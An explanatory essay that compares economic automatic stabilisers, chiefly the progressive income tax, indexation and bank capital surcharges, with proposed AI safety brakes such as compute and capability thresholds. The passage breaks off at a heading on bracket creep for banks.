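# Automatic stabilisers as a model for AI safety brakes

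## What an automatic stabiliser is, and what an AI version would have to do

An automatic stabiliser is a standing rule whose effect strengthens or weakens with economic conditions, without anyone making a new decision. The progressive income tax is the standard example, because it takes a larger share of people's income in a boom than in a slump. Unemployment insurance is an example on the spending side, since payments rise as people lose jobs and fall as they find new ones. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* counts both among the parts of the budget that move with the business cycle without any change in the law.

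The alternative to an automatic stabiliser is a discretionary decision, which a legislature, regulator or company makes case by case. Examples include a stimulus bill and a government's order to delay a particular AI model. Some AI researchers would like rules that need no such order because they are already in force and become stricter as AI systems grow more powerful. As in economics, the main attraction is that automatic rules save time.

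### Three delays

A discretionary decision takes time because people have to notice the problem, decide what to do about it, and carry the decision out. Noticing alone is slow. An economics textbook from Macmillan puts the wait for usable figures at one to six months, and several quarters can pass before the figures confirm a recession.

Deciding on a stimulus can take years. According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, John F. Kennedy received a proposal in 1960, while running for president, for a tax cut to end that year's recession. He recommended it to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession had ended. Congress moved much faster in the Great Recession. According to Brookings' *What are automatic stabilizers?*, a first stimulus act became law in February 2008, two months after the recession began. But the largest package came five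 quarters after the start, when spending on automatic stabilisers had already reached 2 percent of potential GDP (the most that the economy can produce sustainably). The legislated stimulus also ended too soon, in 2013, while unemployment was still high and the automatic stabilisers were still operating.

The classic comparison of automatic and discretionary policy is the economist Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), which distinguishes three delays: in noticing the need for action, in deciding on and carrying out the action, and in the action's effect on the economy. An automatic rule eliminates the first delay and can shrink the second to almost nothing, for instance if employers withhold tax from each pay packet. The third remains, and Friedman conceded that if it were long and variable enough, even an automatic rule could push at the wrong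 moments and make economic swings worse. But he argued that a discretionary measure usually suffers from that delay too, in addition to the other two.

Friedman's proposal still required some discretion. Somebody had to choose the level of national income at which the budget should balance, though he thought governments could leave that level unchanged for five or ten years at a time.

AI policymakers also have trouble recognising problems in time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities rise quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A rule written in advance allows a faster response later, but its drafters still face the dilemma and must make the hard judgement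 sooner, when they know even less.

### What an AI rule could measure

A tax office has income to work with. For AI the two main candidates are computing power and capability.

Developers train a model by running it on vast numbers of examples and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total computation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

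Compute is useful because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make this point in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but they also call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, and a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many more. Tax law handles a similar problem through indexation, which adjusts a threshold automatically as prices or incomes rise. An AI law could index its threshold to typical training compute. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer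 FLOP, so a threshold that rises with typical compute would exempt increasingly capable models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on whether the law is meant to cover the few largest models or every model above some level of danger.

The training count also excludes inference, the computation that a finished model uses to produce its answers, even though developers can improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of current and proposed thresholds, found that all of them leave inference out. It concludes that they remain useful for screening models at the training stage but do not govern what happens afterwards. A law could also measure the company instead of the model. The Carnegie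 Endowment (2025) suggests a trigger based on a developer's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on its total research compute, which is all the computation it uses to develop AI, including experiments and training runs, but not to serve customers.

A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that calls for stated safeguards once testers find it in a model. A typical example is giving a novice real help with building a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such thresholds to safeguards, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had one. Koessler and her co-authors regard capability as the better trigger for safeguards because it is closer to the harm. A limit on risk itself would be closer still. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight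 and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough to enforce such a limit.

### Steps and slopes

A stepped rule imposes a whole set of duties at one threshold, while a sloped rule increases the burden continuously, or in many small steps, as the measured quantity rises. For example, a hypothetical stepped law might charge a developer a flat $100 once it has used 100 units of compute, while a sloped one might charge $1 for every unit above 100.

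| Units of compute used | Charge under the stepped rule | Charge under the sloped rule | Sloped charge per unit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 101 | $100 | $1 | $0.01 |
| 200 | $100 | $100 | $0.50 |
| 400 | $100 | $300 | $0.75 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $900 | $0.90 |

The marginal rate is the tax on the next unit of income or compute. The average rate is the total tax divided by the total number of units. Above 100 units, the sloped law has a constant marginal rate of $1, but its average rate keeps rising, so larger users pay more per unit. The stepped law gives a developer at 99 units a strong reason to stop there, but once past the line, the developer can grow tenfold without paying any more tax.

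Most proposals for international AI agreements are stepped. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give figures. All four would prohibit an activity above a set level of compute, which for training varies from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Three of the four would also require developers to get a licence or accept monitoring above a lower level. These three therefore have two steps, and the requirements don't change between them.

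In *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, Blanchard and Summers reserve "automatic" for mechanisms without an explicit trigger. They call a measure "semiautomatic" if it switches on when, for example, unemployment passes a specified level. The income tax needs no trigger because each bill depends on one taxpayer's own income. Blanchard (2024) observes in *Fiscal policy as a stabilization tool* that it works without anyone knowing the state of the whole economy. A compute threshold has the same advantage because each developer can count its own FLOP, but a rule tied to the progress of AI in general first requires an agreed measurement of that progress.

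Part of the case for slopes is that they adjust the size of the response. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025) argue in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers* that the key advantage of stabilisers is that both the timing and the amount of support adjust continuously, whereas legislators change them in discrete steps. A stepped rule can get the timing right, but its drafters have to guess the right amount in advance.

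### How the idea reached AI policy

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, May 2024) is the clearest early statement of the idea for AI. It called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced rapidly and would relax if progress slowed. The reason was political as much as technical. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on a conditional rule, because those who expect slow progress should also expect the strict requirements never to apply.

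The paper is short and does not specify which tests would define a milestone or how much stricter the requirements should become. The word "relax" is also a problem, because a milestone is a level of capability, and that level does not fall when progress slows. A rule tied to it would therefore stay at full strength. The rule could loosen only if it tracked the pace of progress, or if the milestones moved up over time. On a milder reading, the sentence means only that further requirements would arrive later or not at all.

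Dangerous capabilities can also be hard to notice. The same authors write that developers often discover new capabilities only after releasing a model, and that tests can show a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A payroll office knows an employee's income on payday, but a capability rule can start late because nobody has found the capability yet. This is why the authors want large safety margins. They also argue that governments should have the power to halt development in response to worrying capabilities, which would be a discretionary decision rather than an automatic rule.

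Another of their proposals comes closer than the milestones to tightening gradually as capability increases. It would require developers to prove that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits by making a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A safety case is harder to make for a more capable system, so the burden on developers would grow with capability even if the wording of the law never changed.

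The phrase "automatic stabilizers" had entered the AI debate two months earlier with a different meaning. *AI's Automatic Stabilizers* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used it to mean existing law that governs AI without any action by Congress. Its examples, which draw on work by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, include consumer protection, copyright suits, tort law (compensation for harm), product recalls and insurance. In February 2023, for instance, the US road safety regulator compelled a recall of Tesla's driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles.

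These mechanisms don't need a decision from Congress, but most need one from someone else. A regulator has to order the recall and a court has to rule on the copyright claim, so they face the same delays that stabilisers are meant to avoid. Insurance is a partial exception, because if insurers charge more for riskier uses of AI, those uses become more expensive without an official having to step in.

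### Damping a swing and slowing a trend

An economic stabiliser damps swings around a trend. An AI brake is usually meant to slow the trend itself.

The Congressional Budget Office measures automatic stabilisers by the gap between actual and potential output, so their size is zero when the gap is zero. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, they reduce deficits in some years, increase them in others, and on average do neither. Governments turn to discretionary policy when a change persists, as LibreTexts' *Automatic and discretionary fiscal policy* explains.

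AI has so far shown no such cycle. Training compute has grown steeply, and there is no accepted estimate of a sustainable level for it to fluctuate around. The proposals therefore concern pacing, which means deliberately moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, considers a temporary halt to improving the most capable models, and rules that would reserve most of a company's computing power for outside customers and safety work.

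Even a brake that acted only on spurts in AI progress would slow the long-run trend, unless something sped progress up again in slow periods. Blanchard makes the equivalent point about public debt, which drifts upward if a government supports the economy in slumps and does not recover the money in good times.

Slowing a trend, unlike damping a swing, risks creating an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a restriction and developers can use the accumulated gains once it ends. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors reported in 2024 that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient, which together make a budget go 3.5 times as far each year. If both trends continued through a two-year halt to large training runs, the same budget would go about twelve times as far afterwards.

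A law could make an AI brake more like an economic stabiliser by setting a target pace for AI development and restraining only development that exceeded it. Somebody would have to choose that pace, as the government in Friedman's proposal had to choose a target income, but with less evidence. Economists can estimate how much output an economy's labour and capital will sustain, but no statistical office measures how quickly safety research and public institutions can keep up with AI, which determines a safe pace.

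### Four questions to put to a rule

Four questions test how far any given rule resembles a stabiliser.

1. *Does the rule fix in advance both what it measures and how it responds?* The economist Claudia Sahm designed a recession trigger that does the first part well. It takes the average unemployment rate over three months and subtracts the lowest value of the previous twelve. A result above half a percentage point is the signal. As Money and Banking's *The Case for Strengthening Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers* reports, this has given essentially no false alarms since 1970 and has come on average within four months of a recession's start. A law that tells a regulator to act on "serious" capabilities leaves both the measurement and the response to be argued over at the time.

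2. *Does the response grow with the quantity?* For a compute rule, this means asking what changes for a developer that is already over the line and then uses ten times as much.

3. *Does it relax when the quantity falls?* Blanchard prefers a measure that stays in place until the variable crosses its threshold again over one that ends on a set date. With AI it also matters whether the quantity can fall at all. A company's research compute can, and so can the pace of progress, but the FLOP that went into a finished model are a historical fact.

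4. *Who can suspend it?* Congress can rewrite the tax code, but until it does, the tax goes on working, so political deadlock protects the rule. A company can revise its own safety framework without asking anyone. Some power to override is still useful. Dynan and Elmendorf point to March 2020, when everyone could see that much of the economy was about to shut down and the official data did not yet show it. Congress acted faster than a rule tied to those data would have. An AI rule may need an override for the same reason, and it makes a great difference whether the override can only tighten the rule or can also loosen it, and whether the developer under restraint is the one who holds it.

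## The progressive income tax: how it damps a boom, and by how much

The four questions are easy to answer for the income tax. It responds to each taxpayer's yearly income, a published schedule of rates fixes the response, the bill rises and falls faster than that income, and only the legislature can change the schedule. But estimates of how much of an economic shock the tax absorbs range from more than a third to almost nothing, largely because economists have measured different things.

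### A worked example

Suppose a country taxes income at 10 percent up to $50,000 and at 40 percent above that. A worker on $60,000 pays $5,000 on the first $50,000 and $4,000 on the rest, and keeps $51,000. In a boom her income rises by 10 percent, to $66,000. She pays 40 percent of the extra $6,000, so her after-tax income rises by $3,600, or only 7.1 percent, to $54,600. If her income instead fell by 10 percent, her after-tax income would fall by 7.1 percent.

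The general formula needs only the marginal rate *m* and the average rate *a*. When income *y* rises by a small amount Δ*y*, the taxpayer keeps (1 − *m*)Δ*y* of the increase. She was already keeping (1 − *a*)*y*. Dividing one by the other gives the growth of her after-tax income:

growth after tax = growth before tax × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *a*)

Here the marginal rate is 40 percent and the average rate is 15 percent ($9,000 out of $60,000). The ratio is 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71, so 10 percent growth in pre-tax income becomes about 7.1 percent growth after tax.

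The ratio is below 1 whenever the marginal rate exceeds the average rate, as it does under a progressive tax. Under a flat tax the two rates are equal and the ratio is 1, so after-tax income grows as fast as pre-tax income, however high the rate.

| Tax | After-tax income on $60,000 | After-tax income on $66,000 | Growth after tax | Share of the extra $6,000 taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive, 10% and 40% | $51,000 | $54,600 | 7.1% | 40% |
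| Flat, 15% | $51,000 | $56,100 | 10% | 15% |
| Flat, 40% | $36,000 | $39,600 | 10% | 40% |

The flat 40 percent tax takes $2,400 of the raise, as much as the progressive tax does, but after-tax income still grows by the same percentage as pre-tax income. A tax can therefore take a lot of money without damping percentage growth.

The damping also varies with income. Under the progressive schedule above, a worker on $40,000 who gets a 10 percent raise stays in the 10 percent bracket, so after-tax income also rises by 10 percent. The same raise increases after-tax income by 7.1 percent at $60,000, 8.0 percent at $100,000 and 9.8 percent at $1 million. As income climbs, the average rate approaches the 40 percent marginal rate, and the tax behaves more like a flat one. Among incomes above the threshold, a single-threshold schedule therefore damps growth most just over the line and least at the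 very top. This is awkward for a progressive tax on compute, whose main targets would be the largest users.

To damp everyone's income swings equally, a progressive tax needs a marginal rate that keeps rising with income. *Optimal Automatic Stabilizers* (McKay and Reis, 2021) uses such a schedule. A person with income *z* before tax keeps λ*z*^(1−τ), where λ sets the overall level of tax and τ sets how progressive it is. The ratio (1 − *m*)/(1 − *a*), where *m* is the marginal rate and *a* is the average rate, then equals 1 − τ at every income. With τ at 0 the tax is flat, and with τ at 1 everyone has the same after-tax income. For any value in between, the marginal rate approaches 100 percent as income grows.

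### Four channels

Damping swings in workers' after-tax income steadies the economy only if it changes what people buy or how much they work. McKay and Reis (2015), in *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, distinguish four channels through which this could happen, and the progressive income tax operates through all of them.

The best-known channel is disposable income. In a boom the tax leaves households with less extra money to spend, so they add less to demand, and firms that are slow to change their prices expand production less. This works only for households whose spending follows their current income. A household that sees a raise as temporary may save most of it, in which case the tax mainly reduces saving, not spending. In McKay and Reis's model, people who are out of work and have almost no savings spend nearly half of an extra dollar, while highly skilled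 people in work spend about three cents.

A progressive income tax can also damp a boom by changing incentives to work. If a boom lifts people into higher brackets, an extra hour of work earns them less after tax than it would in a slump, and some of them will shift work from good years to bad ones. This happens only if their marginal rate changes. The worker in the example faces a marginal rate of 40 percent at both $60,000 and $66,000, so the boom gives her no new reason to work less.

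Taxes and benefits also redistribute money, which raises total spending if the people who receive it spend more of it than the people who pay would have. Redistribution can also affect hours worked. People without jobs can't reduce their hours when they receive a benefit, but the people who pay for it may work more to make up for the loss. Total hours therefore fall by less in a recession, when more people claim.

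The last channel is social insurance, which has two opposing effects. People who know the state will support them if they lose their jobs have less need to stop spending at the first sign of a recession, which helps sustain demand. But they also save less in good times, so more of them have no savings to draw on when their income drops.

### Bracket creep and indexation

A tax threshold fixed in dollars covers more people every year as prices and pay rise. Suppose prices and pay both go up by 10 percent, so that $66,000 buys what $60,000 bought before. The worker now needs $56,100 after tax to live as she did, but the original schedule leaves her with $54,600. She pays a larger share of her income in tax, although her real income before tax has not risen. Economists call this bracket creep.

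Indexation removes it by raising the threshold in line with prices. If the 40 percent bracket starts at $55,000 instead of $50,000, she pays $5,500 on income below that threshold and $4,400 on income above it, and keeps exactly $56,100.

Congress did not index the US tax brackets to inflation until 1985. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Adjusting the Individual Income Tax for Inflation*, the 30 percent bracket for a single taxpayer began at $15,000 from January 1979 to December 1981, while consumer prices rose by more than 37 percent. Brackets were also narrow. The 1978 schedule had 26 of them for single people, compared with seven in 2022, so an ordinary raise often moved a taxpayer into a higher one. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated at the time that inflation would add more than $22 billion to federal revenue in fiscal year 1981. Income tax revenue reached 9.3 percent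 of GDP that year, according to CBO's *Sources of the Growth and Decline in Individual Income Tax Revenues*, before the 1981 tax cuts reduced it.

An unindexed tax restrains an inflationary boom more than an indexed one does, but the restraint continues after the boom ends. Prices rarely fall, so people stay in the higher brackets until a legislature cuts the rates. Inflation can also run high during a recession, as it did in 1980, and the tax then restrains an economy that is already shrinking. Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, quoted in Reason's *High Inflation Means Rising Tax Bills*, calls bracket creep "an unlegislated tax increase". More than a dozen US states still had unindexed brackets when that article appeared.

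Even if Congress indexed every part of the income tax to inflation, rising real incomes would still move a growing share of income into higher brackets, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Why Individual Income Tax Revenues Grow Faster Than GDP*. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that individual income taxes will rise from 8.6 percent of GDP in 2026 to 9.1 percent in 2036. In its analysis of CBO's February 2026 outlook, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog, attributes the rise partly to this "real bracket creep" and partly to expiring tax cuts. The Tax Policy Center's *Why Individual Tax Revenues Will Grow Even If Congress Doesn't Raise Taxes* also lists provisions that have no inflation adjustment, such as the surtax on net investment income.

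So the choice of index determines what the tax restrains. If thresholds followed average income without delay, a boom that raised everyone's pay by 10 percent would raise the thresholds equally, and the tax would damp nothing. If thresholds never moved, long-run growth would eventually carry almost everyone deep into the top bracket, where the damping fades because the average rate is close to the marginal rate. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in a similar way. To damp booms without restraining trend growth, a tax needs thresholds that follow the trend in incomes but not the swings around it. Indexing to prices is a compromise, because real income gains in a boom still face higher rates, but the share of income taken in tax slowly drifts upward.

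### How much of a shock the tax absorbs

The simplest measure of a stabiliser is the share of a change in income that it takes. Alan Auerbach and Daniel Feenberg calculated this share for the United States in *The Significance of Federal Taxes as Automatic Stabilizers* (2000), using TAXSIM, a computer model of the tax code. Feenberg's *Response of taxes to a uniform change in income* describes the experiment. They raised all income, and all deductions that depend on income, by 1 percent on every tax return in their sample, recalculated each bill, and divided the total change in tax by the total change in income. The result is in effect the national average marginal tax rate, weighted by income.

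For the years from 1962 to 1995 this came to between 25 and 35 percent. Auerbach and Feenberg also estimated how much the tax steadied spending, assuming that it could do so only for households without savings to draw on, which they judged to be about two thirds of all households. *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis*, a 2010 working paper by Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, reports in its literature review that this reduced the contribution to about 15 percent of the initial income shock. Auerbach and Feenberg concluded that federal individual taxes offset perhaps 8 percent of a shock when it is measured against GDP, which is a larger base than the income on tax returns.

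*Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) extended the method to Europe and to benefits. It used household data for 19 European countries and the United States to calculate how disposable income would change if every household's gross income fell by 5 percent. It applied the tax and benefit rules in force before 2008 to exclude governments' emergency measures. Taxes and benefits together absorbed 38 percent of the simulated shock in the EU and 32 percent in the United States.

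The gap between the United States and Europe is smaller than the reputation of European welfare states implies. Through the personal income tax alone, the United States absorbed more than the EU average. Within Europe, the total share absorbed ranged from 25 percent in Estonia to 56 percent in Denmark. The US figure is higher than Auerbach and Feenberg's because Dolls and his co-authors also counted state income taxes and unemployment benefits.

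In a recession, a few people usually lose their jobs and most keep theirs, rather than everyone taking a 5 percent pay cut. When Dolls and his co-authors modelled the same total loss of income as the result of higher unemployment, the share absorbed rose to 47 percent in the EU but only to 34 percent in the United States. Generous unemployment benefits account for much of the difference, and a test based on equal pay cuts largely leaves them out.

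The effect on spending was again much smaller than the effect on income, and it depended heavily on which method was used to identify households that could not borrow or draw on savings. The methods were based on financial wealth, home ownership and survey answers.

| Share of the shock offset | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cut in incomes: effect on disposable income | 38% | 32% |
| Equal cut in incomes: effect on spending | 4–22% | 6–17% |
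| Rise in unemployment: effect on disposable income | 47% | 34% |
| Rise in unemployment: effect on spending | 13–30% | 7–20% |

All these simulations hold behaviour fixed, so nobody works more or less, or starts claiming a benefit they had passed up, in response to a change in the rules. This separates the arithmetic of the tax system from everything else that happens in a recession, but it also excludes any effect that works through incentives.

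The Congressional Budget Office estimates how government revenue moves with output and how benefit spending moves with unemployment. Its 2024 estimates give a rare measurement of stabilisers restraining a boom. It put output that year 1.0 percent above potential and estimated that stabilisers would cut the federal deficit by $124 billion, or 0.4 percent of potential GDP. The budget therefore drew about 40 cents out of the private economy for every dollar of output above potential. In the weak economy of 2012, stabilisers instead increased the deficit, accounting for $386 billion of the $1,089 billion total, according to an earlier CBO estimate that McKay and Reis cite.

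The 2024 figure may understate the restraint in a boom when share prices also soar. Large stock market swings notably affect capital gains tax, but CBO leaves those effects out because their link to the business cycle is too irregular to estimate reliably.

CBO has since published a related report, *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, covering 2026 to 2036. It describes four economic scenarios worse than the official forecast. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over ten years. These figures cover the response of the whole budget and don't isolate the effect of the stabilisers.

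### How much steadier output becomes

None of these estimates shows what would happen to the economy without the stabilisers. Nobody can test that on a real country, so McKay and Reis tested it in a model economy they built.

Their model has two groups of households. One is patient, owns the firms and can insure itself against personal misfortune. The other is impatient, holds little wealth and risks losing work and then exhausting its unemployment benefits. Firms change their prices only occasionally, and a central bank sets interest rates in response to inflation. They fitted the model's taxes and benefits to the US budget of 1988 to 2007, and its business cycle to data from 1960 to 2011. Then they removed or weakened one stabiliser at a time and recorded the change in the variance of output, a standard measure of how widely output swings around its average.

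| Change to taxes and benefits | Variance of output | Variance of consumption | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat tax replaces the progressive income tax | +0.2% | −6.7% | +4.5% |
| Unemployment and poverty benefits fall by 80% | +6.0% | −1.3% | 0.0% |
| Sales, property and corporate tax rates fall by a tenth | −1.0% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| All of these together, with smaller swings in the deficit | −2.3% | +12.3% | +5.7% |

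Replacing the progressive tax with a flat one that raised the same revenue barely reduced the stability of output, and it raised average output by about 4.5 percent. The progressive tax has a weak stabilising effect mainly because the US schedule is fairly flat above the median income. A boom therefore barely changes most workers' marginal rates and gives them little reason to shift work between years. The tax also redistributes mostly between people who have jobs, and those who gain from it respond by working somewhat less. Average output is higher under the flat tax because high earners face lower marginal rates, save more and so finance more investment.

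Benefits reduced volatility far more than income taxes did, relative to their size. Personal income taxes came to about 11 percent of GDP in the paper's data, and the unemployment and poverty benefits it studied came to less than 1.5 percent. Yet cutting the benefits raised the variance of output by 6 percent and the variance of hours worked by 9 percent. This effect came mostly from redistribution and social insurance. The disposable income channel, which dominates policy discussion, contributed very little.

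In the row for all the changes together, the variance of consumption rises, although it falls in each separate experiment. This is because, in the combined experiment, the government cuts its purchases when recessions push up its debt, which leaves more resources for private consumption. Weaker stabilisers mean smaller deficits and smaller cuts, so consumption gets less of that support.

A progressive tax can even make output less steady. McKay and Reis also ran a version of their model in which the impatient households, four fifths of the population, spend everything they earn. In that version, switching to a flat tax lowered the variance of output by 15 percent. Much of the reduction came from how a progressive tax interacts with interest rates. When the central bank cuts rates, saving becomes less attractive, so people spend more and a boom begins. Under a progressive tax, the boom pushes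 savers into higher brackets, so they keep even less of their interest and have still more reason to spend.

The stabilisers mattered more when the central bank was less effective. In the main version of the model, the bank raises interest rates by about 1.55 percentage points for each point of inflation. When this response was cut to 1.03, so that the bank barely restrained demand, weakening all the stabilisers raised the variance of output by 14 percent instead of lowering it. In a simulated slump where interest rates were already at zero and could not go lower, output fell by 4 percent and consumption by 6 percent with the stabilisers in place. With weaker stabilisers, output fell by a further 1 percent and consumption by a further 2. The poorer group suffered most, and its consumption fell by 15 percent instead of 10. Solving this case required simplifying the model, for instance by fixing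 the stock of capital, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Even the main results depend on a lot of modelling. Corporate tax revenue falls during booms in the model, but it rises in the US data. The model also takes the unemployment rate as given, so in the model stabilisers can't prevent job losses by supporting demand, and generous benefits can't discourage people from looking for work.

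McKay and Reis's 2021 paper corrects this last omission. In its model, fear of unemployment makes people save more and spend less, which reduces demand and causes more unemployment. Unemployment benefits weaken that loop. McKay and Reis asked what level of benefits and what degree of tax progressivity a government should choose, with and without business cycles. Business cycles justified substantially more generous benefits but hardly changed the best degree of progressivity, because a steeper tax adds little stability compared with the work it discourages. A government may still want a progressive tax to reduce inequality or insure people against bad luck, but on this evidence, steadying the economy is a poor reason to make the tax steeper.

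### Absorbing income and steadying output

The finding that a tax system absorbs 32 percent of a shock is compatible with the finding that a progressive tax changes the variance of output by 0.2 percent, because the studies compare different things.

Dolls and his co-authors compare the existing system with one that has no taxes or benefits. McKay and Reis compare a progressive tax with a flat tax that raises the same revenue, so the 0.2 percent is the effect of progressivity alone. Much of the absorption that Dolls and his co-authors measured would remain under a flat tax, because it still takes a share of every extra dollar.

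A tax can absorb shocks to income without steadying output. McKay and Reis prove this with an extreme case. They imagine an economy in which prices adjust freely, households can insure against every personal risk, the income tax is flat, and employment and capital stay constant. Output then varies exactly as much as productivity does, whatever the tax rate. A flat 40 percent tax in that economy would absorb 40 percent of every shock to income, and so score highly on Auerbach and Feenberg's measure, but it would do nothing to steady output.

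Real economies are less extreme, but the tax's effect still shrinks at each stage. Some of the income that the tax absorbs would have been saved, so spending changes by less than income. The central bank would have offset some of the remaining swing in spending anyway by changing interest rates. Dolls and his co-authors hold the central bank's behaviour constant, while McKay and Reis let it respond. When McKay and Reis constrain the central bank, the stabilisers become important again.

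### When governments push the other way

A legislature can undo the effect of the stabilisers by raising taxes or cutting benefits during a slump, as happened in the euro area's debt crisis. *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization* (Dolls, Fuest and colleagues, 2020) calculates the share of a change in income that the tax and benefit system absorbed, including the effect of each year's changes to the rules. Governments reinforced the stabilisers in 2008 and 2009 but then tightened policy sharply, and the share fell from 48 percent in 2008 to 24 percent in 2011. In some of the worst-hit countries it was negative in some years, which means that taxes and benefits made the loss of income worse.

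Governments also did not reliably compensate for weak automatic stabilisers. In their earlier study, Dolls, Fuest and Peichl found no correlation between the weakness of a country's stabilisers and the size of the stimulus programmes it passed during the financial crisis.

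## Two rules from finance: capital surcharges that rise with bank size, and trading halts

Governments levy income tax to raise money, and any steadying effect is a by-product. Two rules from finance are closer to safety regulation, because their purpose is to prevent harm. One requires the largest banks to hold more capital the more damage their failure would do. The other halts stock trading when prices fall too far in a day. The trading halt responds in seconds, while the capital rule takes years.

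### How the capital surcharge works

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which the bank does not have to repay. Shareholders bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Regulators set the capital a bank must have as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

Since 2015 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has had a rule adding a capital surcharge for "global systemically important" banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Eight US banks are in this category. The Fed's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to amend the rule, explains that a bank that falls short of the surcharge currently faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

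Each large bank first calculates a score from five equally weighted categories: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. For each indicator in these categories, the bank divides its amount by a world total for large banks. A bank with 2 percent of the world total on every indicator would score 200. A score of 130 or more puts a bank on the list.

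A listed bank then calculates a second score, which only the United States uses. It drops the category for services that are hard to replace and adds reliance on short-term wholesale funding, meaning large borrowings that lenders can quickly withdraw. It also multiplies most of the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients instead of comparing them with world totals. Each score falls into a band, or "bucket", with its own surcharge, and the higher of the two surcharges applies.

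On the second score, the band from 130 to 229 carries a surcharge of 1 percent of risk-weighted assets, and each further band of 100 points adds half a percentage point. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 280 therefore needs $15 billion of extra capital. If its assets and score both doubled, it would need 3 percent of $2 trillion, or $60 billion, which is four times as much. Because there is no top band, the extra capital required keeps growing faster than the bank.

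The surcharge also differs from an income tax in that entering a higher band raises the rate on all of a bank's risk-weighted assets, while entering a higher tax bracket raises the rate only on income above the threshold. If the bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets moved from a score of 329 to 330, its surcharge would rise from 1.5 to 2 percent, and it would need $5 billion more capital. A bank just below a threshold therefore has a strong reason to stay there.

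The surcharge falls when a bank's score falls, but it adjusts slowly in both directions. A bank calculates its score each year from the previous year's figures. A lower surcharge takes effect the following January, and a higher one a year after that. A bank that grew during 2026 would calculate its new score in 2027 and need the extra capital from January 2029. The increase requires no new decision, but the two-year delay is as long as many legislative delays.

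### Shrinking at the end of the year

Banks calculate many of the indicators from their position on December 31 alone. A bank can therefore lower its surcharge by shrinking for a few days around the new year.

Banks lower their scores at year-end, according to several studies that the Federal Reserve cites. A 2020 note by Fed economists found that listed US banks, on average, made larger year-end cuts than other banks in the face value of their privately traded derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on things such as interest rates. The comparison matters because business may slow in December for reasons unrelated to the surcharge. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), by Markus Behn and colleagues, found larger cuts at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

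The Fed has also noticed that banks' second scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year end. The rule may be working as intended in some of these cases, since a bank that stays smaller all year is less dangerous. But a bank that shrinks only for the measurement is as dangerous as before for most of the year, and holds less capital against that danger. The temporary cuts can also disrupt the markets that banks withdraw from.

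The proposal's first remedy is to have listed banks report yearly averages of daily or monthly values for the indicators they now measure on a single date, so a cut lasting a few days would barely change the score. Its other remedy is to narrow the bands on the second score from 100 points to 20 and raise the surcharge in steps of a tenth of a percentage point instead of half a point.

| Second score | Surcharge now | Surcharge under the proposal |
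|---|---|---|
| 229 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Under the proposal, moving from 329 to 330 would cost the bank in the example $1 billion instead of $5 billion. Banks would be near a line more often, but would gain much less by staying below it. Any AI rule with a few large steps gives developers a similar incentive to stay below a line, since they can plan a training run to finish just under a compute threshold.

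Banks can also exploit the way an indicator is calculated. The Fed now divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower that part of its score by adding risky assets. The proposal would count the dollar amount of funding instead. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorganChase and Bank of America have raised concerns.

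### Bracket creep for banks

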